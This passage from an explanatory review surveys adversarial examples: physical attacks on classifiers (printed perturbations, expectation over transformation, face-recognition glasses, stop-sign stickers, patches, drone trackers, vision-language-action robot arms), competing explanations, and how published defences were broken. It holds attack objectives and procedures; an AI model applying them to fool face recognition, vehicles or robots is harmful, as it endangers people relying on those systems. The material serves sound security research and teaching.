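Kurakin and colleagues measured the combined effect in 2016. They printed ordinary and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on under indoor light, and gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3. They did not adjust their attacks for the printer or camera. Of the adversarial examples that fooled the network in digital form, the table shows the share that still fooled it when printed and photographed. The last column covers images the researchers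 selected because the digital attack produced a wrong label with at least 80% confidence.

| Attack | 2/255, random images | 16/255, random images | 16/255, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.9% | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.3% | 59.6% | 40.0% |
| Repeated steps, least likely label | 17.9% | 27.8% | 12.5% |

The coarse FGSM changes were the most likely to survive being photographed. The iterative attacks did worse on the selected images than on random ones, probably because their high confidence depended on delicate combinations of pixel values. FGSM's 87.5% survival rate overstates its success, because it had fooled the network on only about half the random images to begin with. In the photographs, the network mislabelled 64% of the FGSM images and 20% of the ordinary ones.

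Simulated distortions gave similar results. Changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, while blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone, and this time printing destroyed the plain FGSM and PGD perturbations, so whether perturbations survive printing evidently depends on the equipment. When the attacks took the equipment into account by computing their loss from the network's predictions on the printed and photographed images, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, with perturbation budgets of 16/255 or less.

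### Expectation over transformation

The 2016 photographs were nearly all taken from straight in front, as Wiyatno and colleagues point out. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that such attacks would fail under realistic changes of view, according to the short history in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method they called expectation over transformation, which includes the changes of view in the attack itself:

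minimise the average over r of [loss(θ, r(x′), t) + λ × d(r(x′), r(x))]

Here x′ is the altered image, t is the target label and r is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in lighting. The distance d measures how different the two transformed images look, using a colour scale that roughly matches human perception. λ sets how much that difference counts.

Suppose one perturbation gives the target label a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from the side, and another gives it 80% from both. The losses are 0.01 and 4.61 for the first, an average of 2.31, and 0.22 from both views for the second. An ordinary attack on the front view would choose the first perturbation, but averaging favours the second. The procedure is as follows:

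1. Choose a range of transformations that covers what the camera may see.
2. Draw a random batch of them and apply each to the current altered image.
3. Compute the average gradient of the loss and the distance penalty, working back through each transformation to the image.
4. Take a gradient step, clip the pixel values to the valid range, and repeat with new transformations.

For a solid object, x is the coloured pattern on its surface, and r draws the object from a random viewpoint. Each pixel of the drawing is a weighted sum of pixels in the pattern plus a constant, so the gradient can pass back to the pattern. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views, with at least eight new views at each step. For objects they meant to print, they also simulated camera noise, lighting and the printer's colour errors.

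In simulation, the altered flat images received the target label in 96.4% of random views, and the altered objects in 83.4%. The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. It labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

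This refuted the claim that changing viewpoints always defeat an attack, at least when the attacker has the model's weights. However, an attack that works across a wider range of views generally needs a larger perturbation, which is easier to see.

### Glasses, road signs and patches

Other researchers dropped the small pixel budget and limited where the change could go. Sharif and colleagues altered only the frames of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the image, but could give them any printable colours. They looked for one pattern r that worked on many photographs of the wearer:

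minimise the sum of the losses for the target person + κ₁ × roughness(r) + κ₂ × unprintability(r)

The roughness term penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture poorly. The unprintability term is the product of a colour's distances from all the colours the printer can produce, so it is zero for a printable colour. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of the two terms.

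Three of the researchers wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair, in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. They attacked two networks they had trained themselves, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The glasses prevented recognition in 80% to 100% of photographs, though one wearer needed larger frames to fool one of the networks. Impersonating a randomly chosen person succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs for four of the six pairings of wearer and target, and in about 16% for the other two. With the confidence threshold that a real access system might use, the four higher rates became 48%, 75%, 100% and 100%, and the other two fell to zero.

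Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, confined the change to a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. A mask, a grid of ones and zeros, kept the perturbation inside areas shaped to resemble graffiti. They first ran an attack over the whole sign that favoured few changes, then put the stickers where those changes were concentrated. They averaged the loss over both real photographs of signs at different distances and angles and simulated variations, and penalised unprintable colours.

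They tested the stickers from 15 positions, at distances of up to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. One design made their classifier for US signs output "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 positions, and a version made for a second classifier produced "Speed Limit 80" at 12. In video filmed from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, the two designs succeeded in 84.8% and 87.5% of the sampled frames, respectively.

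The researchers had built both classifiers and cropped each sign by hand before classifying it. With looser, partly random cropping, the average success rates fell to 70% and 60%. A car must also use an object detector to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not fool standard detectors, though Eykholt and colleagues wrote that an improved version did.

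Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker that an attacker can place beside any object. The patch p replaces part of the picture, and its colours are unrestricted:

maximise the average over x, l and r of log P(t | x with r(p) placed at l)

The average covers many photographs x, positions l and rotations or sizes r, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene. Like a universal perturbation, one patch works on many images, but it changes only the area it covers. Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 ImageNet photographs, and larger patches succeeded more often. A picture of a real toaster produced the label "toaster" much less often than a patch designed to do so.

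For the physical test, the researchers put the printed patch on a table next to a banana. VGG-16's classification changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. This was a demonstration on a network used to make the patch, and they reported no success rate for printed patches. The patch also had some effect on another developer's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

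### Commercial cars, drones and robots

Road-sign attacks have mostly failed on cars that people can buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025. They drove the cars at 5 miles per hour past stop signs and speed-limit signs with patches meant to hide the signs from the cars. They used three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues' method, with two surrogate detectors, and tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign.

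Twenty-eight combinations failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded every time. Both targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition, and one used Eykholt and colleagues' method. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original studies had reported an average of 51.6% when transferring the attacks between research models. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars tested here. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. The rebuilt versions matched or nearly matched the published success rates on research models, so a poor rebuild is unlikely to explain the failures.

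Part of the explanation may be that three of the cars, after detecting a sign for one second, stored it in memory until they had driven past it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If a car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack works 90% of the time on each, the sign stays hidden throughout only 35% of the time. An attack that shows the car a false sign needs to succeed only once.

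A driving system can also keep working when one component makes errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites tests in which attacks made a detector miss over 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system. Attacks designed for the whole system can be more effective. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers steered a test vehicle that was programmed to go straight by showing its camera a series of patches on a phone screen. The vehicle followed the full sequence in every run in both test environments, but it was a research platform.

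Consumer drones have proved easier targets. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern that deceived three drone models that use a camera to follow a person. The tracker locked onto a small part of the pattern, so the target seemed farther away and the drone flew closer. The researchers caught a DJI Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and made a DJI Neo and a HoverAir crash.

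Researchers have also attacked robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18-centimetre printed square cut an arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition.

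Making a robot do something specific is harder. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that a patch made a robot arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older attack. That difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers moved patches between variants of another model, the patches worked at most 12% of the time.

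### Whether attackers need invisible changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) questioned whether security concerns justified studying small perturbations. More than fifty papers on defences assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change and found none. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can alter the video visibly as long as it stays watchable. A banned visitor has to look like an ordinary person to the guards, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything.

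Attackers also have easier options, such as knocking over a stop sign or putting a bag over it, which works from every angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Another is to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary images.

Defenders of the small-change test, such as Carlini and colleagues in their case for norm limits, reply that a system must pass it to be secure. The test is also easy to score. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that if the allowed change is small enough, every altered image keeps its original label, so nobody has to label it again. Goodfellow added a partial dissent to the paper, arguing that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Adversarial examples often meet all three conditions, however rare they are among possible images.

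The reply is sound when attackers can send files directly to the model. It is weaker when the model's input comes from a camera, because changes that fool the model in a digital file may not fool it once printed. Passing the test also proves little about larger changes. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of MNIST digits, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network fell to 0%. Random lines drawn across the digits fooled it after a median of six queries.

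### Attacks outside research

The real attacks that Gilmer and colleagues describe are crude. Spammers put advertisements in images designed to get past filters, and pirates crop videos or re-film them from a television screen. Users of Not Hotdog, an app that checks whether a photograph shows a hot dog, fooled it with pictures such as one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. A software engineer's commentary, *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), concludes that the first threat to prepare for is "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things".

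*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) recounts that Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry, later looked for real attackers who compute gradients and could not identify one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack on network intrusion detection systems. A successful evasion may go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that none has happened. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers could use a random search instead of computing gradients.

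## Why small changes fool classifiers

Researchers can compute an adversarial example for almost any image, but they still disagree about why these examples exist. A good explanation has to account for why nearly every correctly labelled image has a very similar image that the classifier mislabels, even though random noise of the same size rarely changes the label. It should also account for why examples made for one network often fool another.

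### Pockets

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, report that experiments after 2013 showed adversarial images fill dense regions, so images very similar to them tend to be adversarial too. Szegedy and colleagues had guessed in 2013 that adversarial images lie in scattered, extremely improbable pockets, which a slightly different change should usually miss. The printed images in the previous section fit the later finding, because a change that had to be exact would not survive being printed and photographed.

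The guess also didn't explain why training should produce pockets. But part of it has held up. An experiment with spheres later showed that mislabelled inputs can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every correctly labelled one.

### Too linear, or not linear enough

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks behave almost linearly, so tiny changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the output. According to Barati and colleagues, Tanay and Griffin reasoned that if this were true, every linear classifier would be vulnerable and the problem would get worse as the number of inputs grew. Tanay and Griffin found that both predictions were false.

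Linearity alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable to small changes. Suppose a linear classifier separates all-white images from all-black ones by adding up n pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01. Changing every value by ε shifts the score by 0.01εn, which grows with n, but the gap between a white image and a black one is 0.01n, which grows just as fast. An attacker therefore has to change every value by 0.5 to reach the midpoint, however many pixels there are. Small changes can fool a linear classifier only if the classes differ little along the direction of the weights.

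In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption of linearity. A network whose only non-linear step is to replace negative numbers with zero is exactly linear within small regions, and its slope changes only where one region meets the next. They found a way to locate every such crossing on the straight line between two images, and found many crossings between images and the FGSM versions that fooled the network. In normally trained networks, a line in the FGSM direction passed through a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. For the middle half of the images, the ratio ranged from 0.99 to 1.76.

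They also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line. The average error was more than 250%, so the gradient that FGSM uses is a poor estimate of the later ones.

Sotoudeh and Thakur go a little too far in concluding that they have falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed only that networks are close to linear, and a count of crossings doesn't show how sharply the slope changes at each one. The 250% error is stronger evidence against the explanation, but it measures error across the whole gradient, while FGSM only needs the loss to end up higher along one direction.

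Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the theory that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input, which under that theory should have made them easier to fool.

It is still true that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. This explains why random noise is mostly harmless, but not why training leaves images so close to the decision boundary.

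### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on.

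They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it classified 20 million new points without error. They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that rescaled the point after every step to keep it on its own sphere, so its correct label stayed the same. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors an average of 0.18 away. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

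A theorem explains much of this. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere. On a circle, all the errors could fit into one short arc, more than 1 unit away from the average point. In 500 dimensions there is nowhere to put them that far away. Each coordinate of a random point is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045, so almost the whole sphere lies close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north. Errors are farthest from everything else when they form a cap around one pole, but a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches to within about 0.10 of the equator. In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about:

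Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into the number of standard deviations below which that share lies, so Φ⁻¹(99%) is 2.33. The limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 for one error in a million, so making 10,000 times fewer errors only about doubles the distance. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit, which means they were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

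The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. A perfect classifier escapes it, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. Its design gives it a boundary of this form, where z is a rotated version of the input:

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The classifier is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million points, it met this condition and had no adversarial examples. After training on only one million, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of the αs were outside the range. The length of a random point is spread over all 500 axes, so the errors in the αs average out, but an attacker can move the point towards an axis where α is outside the range.

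Ordinary training can create the problem. When the researchers started this network from a perfect setting, more training lowered the average loss but made the worst case much worse, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Barati and colleagues propose a similar explanation for networks in general, in which more data reduces the average error much faster than the largest error. They accept that this explanation can't account for why adversarial examples transfer between different network designs.

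The spheres are also easier to classify robustly than these networks' results suggest. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a modest sample is enough to build a near-perfect classifier from the distances between points. Two random points on the same sphere are nearly always about √2 times its radius apart, which is 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer one.

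*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* and *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, both from 2018, derive similar limits for broader kinds of data. They too assume that the data are spread out enough that any region holding a fair share of them lies near most of the rest. Photographs may instead be bunched together in a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, which would make the limits too weak to matter.

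### Dimples around the data

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel picture natural images as a thin sheet, or manifold, within the much larger space of all possible pixel values. Training rewards a network only for correct labels on the sheet. According to their model, the network first moves its decision boundary close to the whole sheet, then bends the boundary gently so that it passes just above the cats, say, and just below the dogs.

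Every image is then close to the boundary in a direction that leads off the sheet. No natural image lies in that direction, so training never corrects the problem. If the model is right, an attack confined to the sheet should need much larger changes than an unrestricted one, and Shamir and colleagues report that it does.

Leaving the sheet can't be the whole explanation, because the adversarial examples in the spheres experiment never left the data's own surface. But a sphere in 500 dimensions has a 499-dimensional surface, which is hardly a thin sheet, so the experiment is little evidence of how often attacks on photographs leave the sheet.

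### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trace much of classifiers' vulnerability to their training data. They argue that images contain faint patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, so it learns these along with visible features such as ears and tails.

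Their definition covers a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive when an attacker changes each image within the budget. Suppose one feature has an average of 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.3. It still points to the correct label, with an average of 0.5. If another feature has an average of 0.4 and the attacker can lower it by 0.9, the average becomes −0.5 and the feature points to the wrong label, so it is useful but non-robust.

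The key experiment tests whether such features are enough to classify new images:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the classifier give the image its target label.
4. Replace the correct label with the target label. To a person, the new training set seems to consist of mislabelled photographs.
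5. Train a new classifier from scratch on this set.
6. Test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, is a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

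In the training set for the last row, every picture of a dog carried the label "cat". A classifier that had learned only from visible shapes would therefore call dogs cats and score close to zero, below the 10% that guessing would score on CIFAR-10. To reach the score in that row, the new classifier must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered images.

Ilyas and colleagues also built images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was much more resistant to attack than one trained on ordinary images. Since only the data had changed, the training method can't be the only cause of the vulnerability.

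This account explains transfer well. If the faint patterns belong to the data, different networks will learn many of the same ones, and a change that reverses a pattern will fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. This result fits the account, though it comes from only five designs.

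### The objections and the replies

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the study, with replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained traces of ordinary, visible features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the images are relabelled at random, the feature does not predict the new labels, but an attack that shifts it by 0.1 towards each new label creates a weak correlation that a network can learn.

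Goh trained a linear classifier using only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels but only 6.81% with the fixed rule, which is worse than guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, so leakage may explain more of the random-label result than Goh suggests. The different total doesn't affect the fixed-rule result.

Another of Goh's comments, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, identified a loophole in the definition, which counts a robust, useful feature combined with a useless, fragile one as useful and non-robust. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this but reply that the fixed-rule classifier could not have succeeded by using such combinations, because the useful part would have pointed to the wrong label.

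Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and collected the 18,768 training images it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an "8". A network trained on those pictures then classified 91% of real digits correctly. On this view, the labels carry information about the first network that lets the new one partly copy it.

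Engstrom and colleagues reply that they had themselves proposed that a network's features are copied, and that the copy works on new images only if those features do. Another critic provided their best evidence against Wallace's reading.

That critic was Nakkiran (2019), whose *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* presents adversarial examples that exploit the quirks of one network. The attack pushes that network towards a wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the correct one. The table compares these examples with ordinary PGD examples on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of at most 8/255. The last column gives the accuracy on the ordinary test set of a new network trained on each kind of example, labelled by a fixed rule.

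| Attack | Fools its own network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

A network can have adversarial examples that contain nothing useful. The labels on these examples matched the first network's predictions, yet a new network trained on them learned nothing about the correct labels, so training on labels that match a network's predictions is not enough to copy it. Engstrom and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They think the result supports their explanation of transfer, because the examples that taught the new network nothing also failed to transfer.

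Both sides are partly right, and their results are compatible, but one reply from Engstrom and colleagues is doubtful. They say that classifiers trained on the fixed-rule images follow the hidden patterns more than the visible shapes. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with PGD, that was true for an L2 budget (33.2% against 27.3%) but not for the L-infinity budget (23.7% against 40.4%).

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. It contains only black and white squares with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so overfitting caused the vulnerability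 in this case.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how useful these hidden patterns, or non-robust features, are. They trained networks on them in four ways, three of which need no labels, such as filling in missing parts of an image. They then tested how well a simple classifier worked on what each network had learned, and divided its score by the score with ordinary images. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Adversarial examples made for networks trained one way also rarely fooled networks trained another way.

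Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden patterns are shortcuts for one kind of training. They had extracted the patterns from networks trained with labels, so it isn't surprising that the patterns suited that kind of training best. The result narrows the claim made by Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because they had only claimed that the patterns help with labelling.

### Many features in too few dimensions

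More recently, researchers who study the inner workings of networks have often treated each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with 500 units can hold only 500 directions at right angles, but it can hold many more if they overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes little interference on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

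In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features occurred together. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, apart from one dip in vulnerability when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition.

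Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so the evidence for such networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity of a ResNet-18 into separate features. It did this more accurately for adversarially trained versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images, as the superposition account predicts, but FGSM images activated only 2% more.

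In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which they could recompute the correct label after any change to the input. Each input contains several numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, adversarial examples appeared, and the perturbations PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

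Results on the task also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently when the inputs were independent, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strongly correlated inputs, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

The effect was much weaker in realistic image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. With two dimensions before the final layer, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89, but the network was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, one per class, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded, so something else must have been mainly responsible. Stevinson and colleagues say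 that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause, but the evidence from full-sized networks doesn't yet support this.

### Are people fooled too?

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss the hidden patterns because their eyes are not sharp enough or because they can't take in fine detail across a whole picture. If people do perceive the patterns faintly, the same perturbations should influence them a little.

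Elsayed and colleagues tested this on people in a 2018 study. They made perturbations of up to 32/255 that fooled a group of networks, then showed the altered pictures to volunteers for less than a tenth of a second. Volunteers choosing between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", made more mistakes than with unaltered pictures. They also made more mistakes than with a control, the same perturbation turned upside down, which is just as strong but no longer fits the picture. When a picture showed neither option, people tended to choose the one the perturbation was aimed at.

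In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255. The effect was only a slight bias in a forced choice, whereas a network may confidently give the wrong label. Still, the result suggests that some of what networks pick up is in the images and not just in the networks.

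### Which explanations fit together

Most of these accounts are compatible because they explain different things. The linear argument explains how many small changes add up, and superposition could explain which changes add up in a particular network. The hidden patterns explain why networks trained on similar data share weaknesses. Limited data and overfitting explain why a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no such patterns, as with the spheres and the black and white squares.

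Researchers disagree about whether networks are fragile because of the data or because of the way they store what they learn. Ilyas and colleagues supported the first explanation by making networks more robust through changes to the training images alone. Stevinson and colleagues supported the second by giving a network more dimensions, which removed adversarial examples from a simple task. Both factors evidently matter, but no one has measured how much each contributes in a large network trained on photographs.

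None of these accounts predicts how large a perturbation a given photograph needs, or how many of a network's adversarial examples will fool other networks and how many, like Nakkiran's, will fool only that one. The one exact formula for perturbation size applies only to spheres. The experiments behind the accounts also used small classifiers with fixed lists of labels. Perturbations made on CLIP models can change how commercial chatbots describe an image. Shared patterns are a natural explanation, but outsiders can't inspect the chatbots' weights to check.

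## How defences failed and what attacks they led to

Researchers began building defences long before they had an agreed explanation of adversarial examples. Some defences train the model on adversarial examples, some add a detector for altered images, and some try to clean the perturbation out of an image before classifying it. Most later failed against new attacks. Defensive distillation, for example, stopped the attacks of 2015 but failed against new ones a year later. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), attackers had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences by 2025. Researchers now rarely count breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack studies tend to break eight to thirteen at once.

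Attackers have an easier job than defenders because one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

Many defences stopped gradient attacks without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking: the model gives an attacker no useful gradient to follow, although misclassified images still lie close by. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They called the result obfuscated gradients and found three kinds:

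- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values.
- Stochastic gradients vary at random, because the defence randomly changes the image or the network on every run.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output back in. This acts like an extremely deep network, and the slopes become too small or too large to use.

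They also listed five warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, allowing larger changes to the image does not raise the success rate, and attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some images. The last is a clear sign of a faulty attack, since an attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture.

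Some researchers then took the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case of masking, particularly in defences that add random noise to the network. A defence that shows one of the signs isn't necessarily broken, either. Square Attack narrowly beat gradient attacks on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which suggests only slight masking.

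### Substitute gradients

Suppose a defence applies a cleaning step g to the image and then a classifier f. If g has no useful slopes, the attacker can borrow some. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the image through g and f as usual on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it replaces g with a similar function that does have useful slopes. A cleaning step should leave an ordinary image almost unchanged, so the simplest substitute is a function that does nothing:

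slope of f(g(x)) at x ≈ slope of f at g(x)

If g rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, 0.52 becomes 0.5. Raising the value by 0.001 makes no difference after rounding, so the true slope is zero and PGD doesn't change the value. BPDA uses the slope of f at 0.5 instead. If that slope is positive, four steps of 2/255 raise the value from 0.52 to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The defence has then enlarged a change of 0.031 to one of 0.1.

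The substitution should apply only to the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also applied it to the forward pass, the attack failed completely against one defence and was much less effective against another.

Attackers handled randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws, as expectation over transformation does for changes of view. They handled vanishing and exploding gradients by changing the variable they optimised. If a defence replaces each image with the nearest one that a generator h can produce, the attacker can search over the generator's input z instead of over pixels. The defence leaves h(z) unchanged, so the attack no longer needs the gradient of the cleaning step.

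Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from ICLR 2018, all supposedly secure against white-box attacks. They left out two others that came with proofs. Where a defence also used adversarial training, the table gives the accuracy without it.

| Defence | Images | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes pixel values as strings of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
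| Detects adversarial images | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Resizes and pads the image at random | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| Makes the image more typical, using a generative model | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Replaces the image with a generator's nearest output | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
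| Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Trains on one-step examples and on examples made for an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and the MNIST defence as partly broken. The CIFAR-10 budget was about 8/255, except in the last row, which used half that. Training on PGD examples therefore performed far better than the other CIFAR-10 defences.

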